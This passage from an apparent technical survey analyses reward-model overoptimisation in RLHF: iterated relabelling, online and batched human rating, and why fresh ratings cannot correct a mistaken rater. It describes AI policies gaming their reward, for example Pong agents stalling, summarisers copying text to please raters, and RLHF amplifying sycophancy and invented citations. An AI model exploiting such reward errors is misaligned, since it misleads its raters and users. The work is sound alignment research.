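The curve is an empirical fit, with no theory behind its shape. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it cannot hold for very small $d$, but a version with a finite slope extrapolated worse. Gao and colleagues had a stricter test for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. They chose the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. For reinforcement learning, they chose the curve after seeing all the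 data, then checked whether a fit to the early part of training predicted the later part.

To extend the curve to several rounds, suppose that the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each. Each round adds $(d/k)\big(\alpha - \beta \log(d/k)\big)$, and adding up $k$ of them gives

$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The gain over a single round of the same total length is therefore $\beta d \log k$.

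| Rounds | Total gain over one round, in units of $\beta d$ | Added by the latest round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

These gains are large compared with what one round can achieve. At the distance where a single round has lost all its gains, the score after two rounds would still be almost 1.9 times the single-round peak.

The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, so that each new reward model is as accurate around the latest policy as the first was around the initial policy. It also assumes that distances add up, so that four rounds of length 5 leave the policy at a distance of 20. If both assumptions held exactly, $k$ rounds, each stopped at its own peak, would gain $k$ times as much as one round, without limit. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to hold only up to some number of rounds, because the curve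 should fail when each round is very short.

According to the formula, extra rounds don't reduce the errors in the $\alpha$ term. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\beta$ term to the policy's outputs moving away from the rated ones, and they link the $\alpha$ term to noise. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a third of the variance of quality. Selecting responses that score 1 point higher then raises true quality by only 0.75 on average, because the rest of the difference is noise. This loss occurs from the start of training, before the outputs have shifted, so rating a newer policy's outputs doesn't remove it. Collecting more ratings might, but the formula doesn't cover that case because it holds $\alpha$ fixed.

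### Four rounds of relabelling

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four-round experiments in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter simulated rater chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They usually repeated each experiment with eight random seeds, and they tested the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions.

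The first comparison covered three ways of using the accumulated ratings, with the policy restarted from the supervised model each time. The reward model was trained on only the latest round's ratings, on an equal number sampled from each round with the total held constant, or on all the ratings pooled. With a single round, the simulated rater's score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at these distances with all three methods. Pooling worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, and sampling was slightly better than using only the latest ratings.

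The configuration that used only the latest ratings gives the best evidence that freshness matters. Its fourth reward model had ratings for the same number of instructions as its first, but held up much better under optimisation. The main difference was that a later policy had written the responses. However, this was the only configuration run with four seeds instead of eight.

The further advantage of pooling probably comes from having more data, since the fourth reward model learned from 4,000 pairs instead of 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, although they used different models and data. If roughly the same threshold applies here, pooling took the reward model from below it to well above it. The equal sample mixed responses from several policies without increasing the total, and it improved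 little on the latest ratings alone, so variety by itself seems to have mattered less. Wolf and colleagues did not compare these runs with a single round trained on 4,000 ratings of the supervised model's responses. That comparison would show how much collecting ratings over several rounds helps a developer with a fixed budget for them.

They also tried reusing the old reward models instead of the old ratings. They averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods was clearly better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score each did nearly as well as pooling the ratings by the fourth round. Both methods require running every past reward model during policy training, whereas pooling adds computation to reward-model training.

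The starting point of each round also affected the results, and restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice. When the policy continued from where the last round had ended, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, and its outputs became less varied. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies led to steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimised badly still did not recover.

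Continuing from the latest policy can work. Ackermann and colleagues did so in their reweighting experiments, where they also moved the KL anchor, and their win rates rose. Wolf and colleagues had trouble, possibly because each round ran long enough for the policy to overoptimise the reward model before the next set of ratings arrived.

Most methods gained little after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. The coverage bound may partly explain this. In the fourth round, each of the four policies that had supplied responses accounts for a quarter of the pooled data, so the policy part of the coverage coefficient is at most 2 for each of them. But training against the new reward model produces another policy, and this limit does not apply to it because it has not supplied any responses.

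In principle, the rounds could settle on a reward model that retraining would leave unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the responses of the policy it produces. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady convergence to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. They note that policy training generally violates this condition. With a weak KL penalty, for example, the exponential tilt turns small score differences into large probability differences.

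The experiment is an imperfect test of the 2022 formula, although its slowing gains resemble the formula's shrinking steps. The formula describes a policy that covers part of the distance in each round and starts the next round where it stopped. A policy that restarts from the supervised model covers the whole distance every round, and its later rounds do better because they have a better reward model, which changes $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The formula holds both constant.

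Continuing from the latest policy, which matches the formula's sequence of rounds, gave the worst results. This doesn't refute the formula, because it divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds, while Wolf and colleagues gave every round the full 6,000 steps. If each round goes well past its peak, the formula adds up the losses too. But it has no term for a policy's outputs becoming less varied, so it would not account for one of the ways in which continuing went wrong.

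### New ratings after every batch

A developer could also shorten the rounds until the reward model and the policy change together. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. Their simulated rater was a much larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. Unlike the simulated raters that always prefer the higher-scoring response, it chose at random with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, so it sometimes preferred the lower-scoring one. They compared four procedures:

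| Procedure | Whose responses the rater judges | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The supervised model's | Once, after all ratings are in |
| Periodic | The latest policy's | Every 25,600 ratings, both models trained again from their starting points on all ratings so far |
| Online | The current policy's | After every 64 ratings |
| Information-directed | The current policy's, in pairs chosen to be informative | After every 64 ratings |

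The periodic procedure is similar to the one that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, which pooled the ratings and restarted the policy. It needs more compute as the rounds get shorter, because each round trains both models again. The online procedure avoids this retraining by making small changes to the existing models.

In each online step, the current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the rater compares two responses chosen at random, and the reward model takes one training step on the 64 choices. The policy then learns from the updated reward model, using the rated pair and the pair with the highest and lowest scores for each prompt. A second batch of 64 prompts, which the rater never sees, supplies more pairs for the same policy step.

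For each pair, the policy update raises or lowers the log-probability of a response $y$ in proportion to

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $P$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that $y$ beats $y'$. If that chance is 80%, the better response gets a push of $0.3 + \epsilon$ and the worse one gets $-0.3 + \epsilon$. Asghari and colleagues call the small positive constant $\epsilon$ an affirmative nudge. Without it, win rates rose and then collapsed. A lower learning rate or a return to an earlier version of the policy also dealt with the collapse, but at the cost of lower win rates.

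This collapse happened even though the reward model received new ratings of the current policy's responses after every 64 prompts, so outdated ratings are an unlikely cause. A change to the policy update prevented the collapse, which suggests that the original update caused it. Some of what looks like overoptimisation in other experiments could have a similar cause.

The information-directed procedure changes which two of the 16 responses the rater sees. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each starting from different random parameters, so that their predictions agree where the ratings determine the answer and differ where they don't. It calculates the variance in predicted choice probability across the networks for every possible pair and sends the rater the pair with the largest variance. For a prompt asking about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive."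 and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

The three-answer example shows why this can help with rare responses. Suppose the networks' scores are centred on the correct values and vary as much as the standard errors after 1,000 ratings, which were 0.18 for detailed answers and 0.53 for invented citations. The networks' estimates of the chance that a plain answer beats one with invented citations then vary by about 10 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for a plain answer against a detailed one. The procedure would send the rater a plain answer and an invented-citation answer whenever both appeared among the 16. With the reference policy, this would happen on about 15% of prompts, whereas two randomly chosen responses would form such a pair only 1.8% of the time.

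With information-directed choices, fewer than 20,000 ratings gave the same win rate against the supervised model as 200,000 ratings did offline. The other two procedures also did better than offline training. The paper's figure of a thousandfold saving at a million ratings is a projection from two fitted curves. It assumes that the offline curve continues to a billion ratings, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment.

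Rating fresh outputs accounts for only part of the measured saving. The information-directed procedure also chooses its pairs, uses the affirmative nudge and trains the policy on the extremes of 16 responses, whereas the offline policy trains on random pairs. However, Asghari and colleagues protected the offline baseline from late overoptimisation by keeping the saved version with the highest win rate on a separate set of prompts. All four procedures pulled the policy toward a moving average of its own recent parameters, so this cannot explain the differences between them. The paper deliberately leaves out too many details for other teams to reproduce the results from it.

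### Fresh ratings that are correct by construction

In each of these experiments, the same model supplied the ratings and judged the final policies, so its ratings of fresh outputs could not be systematically wrong. The results show how quickly relabelling can reduce fitting error, but the experiments do not test whether the rater's judgment remains sound on the new outputs.

Simulated raters of this kind are themselves reward models, trained on human ratings of earlier text. As the policy changes, its outputs can come to differ from that text too. The simulated rater is then extrapolating, like the smaller model that imitates it, but the experiment treats its scores as the truth. If the rater gave invented citations a 2 in the three-answer example, every round of relabelling would give them a 2 again. Measured quality would rise steadily, even though true quality would end up at −0.70 under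 the weakest KL penalty.

### Measured outcomes in place of a rater

For some tasks, researchers can check an output by measuring what it does. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose changes to the training recipes of much smaller language models. A proposal's true quality is how much it lowers the small model's loss on held-out text, and measuring that takes a full training run. They estimate that measuring every proposal in a typical reinforcement learning run could cost over $16 million.

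Lin and colleagues instead used a frozen language model, GPT-6-sol, as the reward model. Its prompt contains the results of past experiments, which it uses to predict how much a new proposal will help. They update the reward model by adding results to the prompt. They began with 100 results from earlier experiments. At three points during the 96 steps of policy training, they ran between 31 and 38 of the proposals that the reward model then rated highest and added the measured outcomes to the prompt. They call this on-policy calibration.

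To test whether the reward model stayed accurate, Lin and colleagues extended training to 128 steps and compared the calibrated version with one that kept the original 100 results throughout. The fixed version ranked 72% of pairs of the policy's proposals correctly at step 16 but only 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. The calibrated version never fell below 61%. The two policies had come to make different proposals, which could explain part of this difference, so Lin and colleagues also scored one set of proposals with both sets of results. At step 96, accuracy was 46% with the original results and 61% with the updated ones.

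One example is a proposed change to how much text NanoChat, a family of small models, processed in each training update. The original results contained no data on this change. The reward model predicted a reward between 0.7 and 1.25 for it, but the measured reward was about −1.46. With the fixed results, the share of NanoChat proposals that included the change grew from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the calibrated run, the first set of measurements included seven such proposals, five of which made the small model worse. The predicted reward then dropped to −1.66, and the share fell to 8% by step 64.

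The calibrated reward model had more and newer results, so a fair test has to hold the number of results constant. The table compares three ways of adding 100 results to the original 100. The gains are for small models that generate text one token at a time, and are given in thousandths of a bit per byte. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text.

| Added results | Average gain |
|---|---|
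| The current policy's highest-rated proposals | 17.06 |
| Random proposals collected before training | 14.76 |
| Random proposals from the current policy | 10.84 |

Fresh results beat old ones only when Lin and colleagues measured the proposals that the reward model rated highest. Policy training is about to make these proposals more common, so an overrated one does the most damage if nobody measures it. When proposals were chosen at random from the current policy, the first set of measurements missed the NanoChat change, which appeared in 80% of NanoChat proposals at its peak.

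The random choice also picked up a misleading result. A change to the attention mechanism of another model family, OLMo, happened to improve the small model used for the test by 1.43%. That measurement was accurate, but the reward model generalised it to other models and began to score the change higher. By step 96, the change appeared in 53% of the policy's proposals for OLMo models that the policy had not trained on, and it made those models worse on average.

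## Studies in which people rated fresh outputs round after round

A simulated rater applies the same rule to every response, so experiments with simulated raters cannot show whether repeated rounds of rating work with people. The best-known studies with human raters date from 2017 to 2023 and used models much weaker than today's. Collecting fresh ratings also tends to coincide with other improvements, such as a larger dataset or better-trained raters, so a fair test has to compare equal numbers of fresh and old ratings.

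### Equal numbers of ratings, gathered early or throughout

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. The reward model learned from these choices while the agent was still training, so new clips came from a recent version of the agent. The team cut the rate of rating requests by about half each time the length of training doubled. This gave them a usable reward model early on and left some ratings for behaviour that appeared later.

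Christiano and colleagues also ran a version that gathered all the ratings at the beginning, to test whether the timing mattered. Each run still used 700 ratings for the robot tasks and about 5,500 for the Atari games, but in this test the ratings came from a simulated rater that knew the true score. The agents trained on early ratings did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots in the same order. The researchers concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

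This comparison isolates the effect of timing well, but the early clips came from an untrained agent. Such an agent seldom wins a point at Pong, so those clips probably contained little evidence that winning points is good. A language model that has been through supervised fine-tuning already writes passable answers, so ratings of its early outputs should cover more of what later policies do, and fresh ratings may help less.

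Ziegler and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models and human raters. In their online runs, raters judged samples from the current policy throughout training. The share of these ratings that the team wanted to have by episode $n$ of $N$ was

$$1 - (1 - n/N)^2$$

The schedule reached 44% after a quarter of the training and 75% by the halfway point. If ratings fell behind schedule, training paused until they arrived. The team retrained the reward model 19 times per run, each time starting from the original language model and using all the ratings so far. In the offline runs, people rated only the original model's samples. Raters then compared the resulting policies on 1,024 texts per task, with three people judging each text and the majority deciding.

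| Task | Ratings behind each policy | Preferred the online policy | Preferred the offline policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story positively | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continuing a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summarising news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Fresh ratings made no clear difference to style. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this is because style takes very little data to learn. They also adjusted the KL penalty to keep the style policies about 6 or 10 nats from the original model, which limited how far the outputs could move from the rated ones.

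The results for summaries are less certain than they look. Sampling error is only about 1.5 points with 1,024 texts, but each policy came from a single training run, and runs can differ a lot. On Reddit posts, a policy trained on 60,000 online ratings won only 40% of comparisons against one trained on 30,000. Doubling the ratings should not make a policy worse, so chance differences between runs can apparently shift a result by 10 points. The online policies beat an even split by 14 or 15 points, which is not much more than that, although they did so on both datasets. The paper's introduction also gives 71% for Reddit posts instead of 64%.

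ROUGE scores, which automatically measure how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, are weaker evidence that online collection helps. Online collection raised the average score by 3.2 points on news articles and 0.1 on Reddit posts, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that even the larger gain could be mostly noise.

### Summarisers that learned to copy

The online summarisers pleased their raters mainly by copying from the source text. The policy trained on 60,000 online ratings copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. But they preferred a simple copy of the text's first three sentences to the policy's summaries in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news articles.

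This preference was partly reasonable, because copied sentences are usually true and the researchers had instructed raters to penalise inaccurate summaries. The instructions didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying policy had made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 6 of 30 on each dataset for the original model.

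However, the researchers had wanted good summaries, and they concluded that the raters were judging something else. Copying is easy to spot, so a rater who mainly looks for it can work quickly. On Reddit summaries, where raters chose the best of four, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and a researcher and a rater only 38%. The last figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, but it suggests that the raters shared a standard that the researchers did not.

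The team measured this agreement on summaries from the original model, so the mismatch existed before the policy changed. Fresh ratings could not correct it, because the raters applied the same standard to the new summaries. The online policy's win over the offline one therefore shows that fresh ratings helped it satisfy these raters. The win is weaker evidence that the online policy wrote better summaries, although the researchers also noticed that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate.

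Collecting ratings online also made poor judgments harder to catch. By the time the labelling company identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from their choices. The company tested raters by mixing in comparisons that several trusted raters had agreed on, but these all used the original model's outputs. As the policy changed, raters could tell the test comparisons from the real ones. The covariate shift also made the tests less useful because passing them showed good judgment only on the kind of text the policy no longer wrote.

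### Ratings in batches

After this experience, Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting ratings in batches, with a fixed reward model during each stretch of policy training. Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team, did so in their 2020 study of summarisation. They sent raters a large batch of comparisons, retrained the reward model on all the ratings so far, and sampled the next batch from whichever policies seemed most useful. They had no systematic plan for choosing those policies, but they did publish the sources of every batch. Adding up the counts shows how much of the data came from policies that had been through reinforcement learning:

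| Generation of reward model | Comparisons | Share with at least one summary from a reinforcement-learning policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | 0% |
| 2 | 41,914 | 0% |
| 3 | 47,145 | 6% |
| 4 | 64,709 | 23% |

The overoptimisation experiment, in which people came to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highest, used the third-generation reward model. The only reinforcement-learning policy in that model's training data had moved 1.8 nats from the supervised model, while at least one policy in the experiment moved 250 nats. The ratings of fresh outputs had therefore given the reward model almost no information about the region where it failed.

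For the fourth generation, raters judged summaries from policies about 4, 9 and 19 nats from the supervised model. The final policy of the same size, 1.3 billion parameters, moved 18 nats, and a 6.7-billion-parameter policy moved 14. Stiennon and colleagues' final policies were therefore no further from the supervised model than the furthest policy people had already rated. Two policies at the same distance can still write different things, but this is a more cautious way to use fresh ratings than training far beyond the rated policies.

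It is hard to say how much the fresh ratings contributed, because the fourth-generation model had 37% more comparisons than the third, and later models also benefited from better training settings and cleaner data. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out ratings by about 1.1 points, so the larger dataset alone should have added about half a point.

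They also compared how well people and the reward model agreed on pairs of summaries written by the same policy. The figures below are for their 6.7-billion-parameter models.

| Policy that wrote both summaries | Two raters agree | Reward model agrees with a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 62.3% |

On the trained policy's summaries, the reward model's accuracy fell by about 7 points and agreement between raters fell by about 10. The reward model may have lost accuracy because the new pairs were harder to judge. Covariate shift may also have caused some of the loss, since the figure for rater agreement after training has a standard error of 6 points. Even so, the reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater did.

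This test can also miss some reward-model errors because both summaries in each pair came from the same policy. If the policy had learned a flaw that appears in nearly all its summaries, the reward model could overrate them all and still rank each pair correctly. Detecting that error requires comparisons with summaries from another source.

Another risk of repeated rounds is that raters' standards change along with the policy. In an early version of their study, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters for scores from 1 to 10, and the scores drifted during training as raters adjusted to the new samples. This was concept shift caused by the changing policy. A reward model trained on pooled scores would have treated an early 7 and a late 7 as equal. Comparisons are less affected because the rater judges both texts at the same time.

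Stiennon and colleagues checked whether raters' standards drifted by including comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Neither source changed, so a change in how often raters preferred one to the other would have meant that their standards had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant. The check covers only familiar kinds of summary, but it is an easy way to test whether raters' standards stay fixed, which treating the problem as covariate shift assumes.

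### Weekly rounds with chat models

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected human ratings in repeated rounds for chat models with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the models and chose between two responses at each turn. For helpfulness, the team collected about 44,000 comparisons of responses from its initial model. Another 52,000 compared responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16. The last 22,000 compared responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the team replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks.

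Crowdworkers preferred the policies trained with the weekly data to those trained only on the earlier data. The newer policies had more ratings behind them as well as fresher ones, so Bai and colleagues ran another experiment that held dataset size and training settings fixed. They present it as further support for weekly updates.

Using equal numbers of ratings does not control for changes in the raters, however. The group of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that its quality improved, which they list as a complication in judging the weekly updates. They selected crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement, and crowdworkers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. The prompts probably changed too, because the team discouraged repetition and experienced crowdworkers may have turned to more unusual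 topics. Either change could have made the later ratings more useful, even if the policy had stayed the same.

Bai and colleagues also report that their final reward model scored the newer responses much higher than the older ones. This is weak evidence that the newer responses were better, because the policies were trained to score highly on closely related reward models, and an overoptimised policy would also get higher scores.

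In conversations, the policy also affects the prompts. A crowdworker's second message responds to the policy's first answer, and both become part of the next prompt. Conversations in this dataset typically had about four comparisons, so most prompts contained text from a policy. The prompt part of the coverage coefficient can therefore grow during training, whereas it stays fixed when every prompt is a single request. Old ratings then come from conversations that the new policy would not have had.

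The reward model's scores were well calibrated on held-out data from the earlier datasets. When a model trained on the helpfulness data gave a response an 80% chance of winning, raters chose it about 80% of the time. But its accuracy fell as Bai and colleagues raised the minimum score that both responses in a pair had to meet. *RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 survey, calls this miscalibration at high rewards and attributes it to developers training the first reward model on low-reward outputs.

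A reward model can become less accurate and still be well calibrated. If raters split 52 to 48 on a pair and the model predicts exactly that, it is perfectly calibrated but still wrong about 48% of the time. Bai and colleagues give three reasons for the drop in accuracy. Good responses may take more skill to tell apart, they were rare in the training data, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Fresh ratings help most with the shortage of good responses in the training data, but they cannot make two nearly equal responses easier to rank.

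According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 14 weekly batches for its chat model, with more than a million comparisons in total. It used newer versions of the model to write the responses as they became available. The share of pairs that raters called nearly equal rose sharply over time, while strong preferences became less common. *Llama 2* attributes this to raters increasingly having to choose between two good responses.

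Fresh ratings are less informative about which response is better when the responses are nearly tied. If their scores differ by 1, about 15 judgments are enough to distinguish the raters' preference from an even split by two standard errors. If the scores differ by 0.2, raters choose the better response only 55% of the time, and about 400 judgments are needed. Bai and colleagues excluded comparisons in which the crowdworker gave the weakest possible preference, so a similar rise in near-ties would have made them discard an increasing share of their ratings.

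Near-ties could have become more common because the responses were improving or because they were becoming less varied, since similar responses are hard to tell apart whether they are good or bad. Meta's later batches also had more raters and longer conversations, so the trend can't be attributed to the policy alone.

### Choosing how often and what to rate

Shorter rounds keep the ratings closer to the current policy, but they are harder to run. Ziegler and colleagues had to connect data collection, reward-model training and policy training in one system, where a bug in any part could stop everything. They found it hard to debug one part at a time and often switched back to offline training to do so. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues supplied ratings at an uneven rate, which could concentrate too many ratings on a narrow range of behaviour. The researchers suggest this is one reason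 human ratings were sometimes less useful in the Atari games than the same number of simulated ones.

Collecting ratings in batches gives developers time to check them, but they need to know when to stop each stretch of policy training. Bai and colleagues tested one possible signal. They split their earlier data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. Both models scored the policy similarly for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model.

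Developers could use such a gap as a sign that they need new ratings, and measuring it requires no additional human work. But the gap would often appear too late. The two halves contain the same kinds of responses, rated by the same people, so both models may overrate an unfamiliar response by the same amount. In the three-answer example, if neither half contained enough invented citations to show that they are bad, the two models' scores could agree while the policy got worse.

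Most of these projects kept the old ratings when they added new ones. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the same choice outside language modelling. People asked an agent to build towers, and the researchers collected 55,000 episodes from a version trained by imitation. They trained a reward model and a new agent, then added ratings of the new agent's behaviour to the old data before the second round. Pooling old and new data also worked best in the simulated experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

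Developers can mix old and new responses within a comparison as well as within a dataset. Consider the three-answer policy at $\beta = 0.25$, which invents citations 84% of the time. If raters compare two of its answers, both contain invented citations in 70% of pairs, so raters can't show how such answers compare with other kinds in those pairs. Only 4% of pairs contain one answer with invented citations and one plain answer. If one answer comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, that figure rises to 75%. Ziegler and colleagues used such mixtures to measure progress, showing raters two samples from the original model and two from the current one. They then added these judgments to the reward model's training data.

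The choice matters because the reward model and the policy shape each other's training. Casper and colleagues treat this joint training as a separate source of problems, and note that developers usually repeat the steps of RLHF or run them at the same time. If raters judge only the current policy's outputs, most of the next reward model's new data will be responses that the previous one scored highly.

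This feedback loop corrects some errors and hides others. Suppose the reward model overrates invented citations, as in the original example. At $\beta = 0.5$, about 221 of every 1,000 fresh pairs contain one answer with invented citations and one plain answer, compared with 18 of every 1,000 pairs from the reference policy. If the raters judge these pairs correctly, the next reward model's training data will contain ample evidence of the mistake.

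Suppose the reward model underrates detailed answers, scoring them −1 instead of 1, but scores the other two kinds of answer correctly. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy gives a detailed answer only 1.3% of the time. About 26 of every 1,000 fresh pairs compare a detailed answer with a plain one, down from 162 under the reference policy. True quality falls from 0.080 to 0.012, yet raters see few of the detailed answers the policy should be giving. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 would push the policy harder towards high scores and leave only about 4 such pairs per 1,000.

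Keeping old ratings limits this loss, because the 162 earlier comparisons remain in the data. Developers can also show raters outputs from several policies at once. Bai and colleagues often did this in the last phase of their project, partly to compare the policies and perhaps to get more varied responses. Casper and colleagues argue that the rated examples should resemble those the model will be used on, with extra examples that are difficult for the reward model. They add that developers with limited budgets must choose between cheap ratings and good ones, and between covering long conversations and collecting more comparisons.

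Difficult examples are hard to find. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the ratings and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. The method also misses errors that the models share. If they all underrated detailed answers by the same amount, their predictions for those answers would match, and the method would not prioritize those answers for rating.

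## Why reweighting and relabelling cannot correct a mistaken rater

Reweighting and relabelling both bring the reward model closer to the rater's judgment of the current policy's responses. If that judgment is wrong, a better reward model only copies the mistake more faithfully. Averaging the two errors defined earlier over the current policy's responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}[r-q] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}[r-h]}_{\text{fitting error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}[h-q]}_{\text{rater error}}$$

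The reward model's score $r$ appears only in the fitting error, so for any given policy, fitting the reward model differently does not change the rater error.

Reweighting can't correct rater error because the rater's preference probability cancels out of the weights, and on-policy relabelling can't correct it because the same rater supplies the new ratings. Ackermann and colleagues present the two as alternative ways to best approximate human preferences on the current policy's pairs. They define the goal of RLHF as maximising a "human" reward, which makes $h$ and $q$ the same by definition. Liu and colleagues similarly introduce the reward as a measure of quality and then assume that it determines how people choose. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, either remedy makes $r$ equal to $h$ up to a constant, so the only remaining error is the rater's.

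### The same scores with a different cause

In the three-answer example, the raters judged correctly and the reward model wrongly scored invented citations at 2. Suppose instead that the raters value invented citations at 2, perhaps because the citations look scholarly and nobody checks them, and that the reward model has learned this perfectly. The scores are the same as before, so the policy at $\beta = 0.5$ is too.

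The developers now collect unlimited fresh ratings, refit the reward model and train again at $\beta = 0.5$. The table shows the policy's true quality.

| | Reward model was wrong | Raters are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before relabelling | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| After relabelling, KL anchor at the reference policy | 0.42 | 0.056 |
| After relabelling, KL anchor moved to the current policy | 0.82 | −0.70 |

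Relabelling corrects the score for invented citations if the reward model is at fault, and moving the anchor then lets the policy build on the detailed answers it already gives. But if the raters are at fault, relabelling changes nothing, and moving the anchor only strengthens the optimisation towards their mistake. The policy's average score rises from 0.83 to 1.81 in this case, so the developers would see the round as a success.

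Fresh ratings from accurate raters reveal the reward model's fault. The model predicts that raters will prefer an answer with invented citations to a plain one 88% of the time, but accurate raters do so only 27% of the time. Mistaken raters do so 88% of the time, as the model predicts. Raters would give the same ratings if those answers really were worth 2, so no test against the raters' own labels can distinguish mistaken raters from accurate ones. A reward model can therefore be well calibrated and highly accurate on held-out ratings even when the rater error is large.

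### When a better fit makes the policy worse

The rater error and the reward model's fitting error can also cancel. Suppose the raters value invented citations at 2, but the reward model scores them at −1 because it has learned from other ratings that false statements are bad. Its fitting error of −3 offsets the rater error of +3, and the policy's true quality is 0.42. If the reward model were trained on enough new ratings to match the raters' preferences, true quality would fall to 0.056.

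*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related difficulty. It imagines training a model to answer questions about what is happening in a vault, using labels from people who watch it on camera. One possible model reports what it has worked out about the vault, while another predicts what a person watching would believe. Both models have the same loss if the people label every training example correctly, but if they make any mistakes, training favours the second model because it reproduces those mistakes.

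The same argument applies to a reward model. When trained on ratings of the reference policy's simpler responses, it may learn either quality or the rater's impression of quality. Adding new ratings of responses that fool the rater makes it more likely to learn the rater's impression.

A reward model won't necessarily copy all of its rater's mistakes. In weak-to-strong generalisation, where a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, the student avoids some of its teacher's errors but not all of them, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). Systematic errors are harder to avoid because fitting them lowers the training loss. As a remedy, the paper proposes describing the actual evaluator to the model during training and an ideal evaluator at deployment, but developers can only describe the mistakes they know about.

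### How policy training finds a fixed mistake

If raters always overvalue invented citations, training changes the responses but not how raters judge them. This is still covariate shift, but reweighting and relabelling don't help because both rely on labels that contain the raters' error.

The coverage bound of Tang and colleagues also applies to rater error, with $h-q$ in place of $r-q$. As in the original example, the mistake adds 0.03 to the average score under the reference policy but 0.78 under the $\beta = 0.5$ policy.

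Relabelling reduces the coverage coefficient $C$ but not the raters' average error under the policy. If all the rated responses came from the $\beta = 0.5$ policy, $C$ would fall from 2.83 to 1, but the average error under that policy would still be 0.78. The raters' root mean squared error on the rated data would rise from 0.30 to 1.53, because far more of the responses would have invented citations.

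Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how policy training amplifies a rater's mistake. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed. They assume unlimited ratings and an unrestricted reward model, which removes the usual sources of fitting error. For any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, they prove that training with a KL penalty changes its probability by

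$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the behaviour's probability under the reference policy, $Z$ is the constant that normalises the tilted policy, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses with and without the behaviour. For invented citations at $\beta = 0.5$, $m_1$ is 54.6 and $m_0$ is 1.58, so the probability rises by 24.9 percentage points, from 1% to 25.9%.

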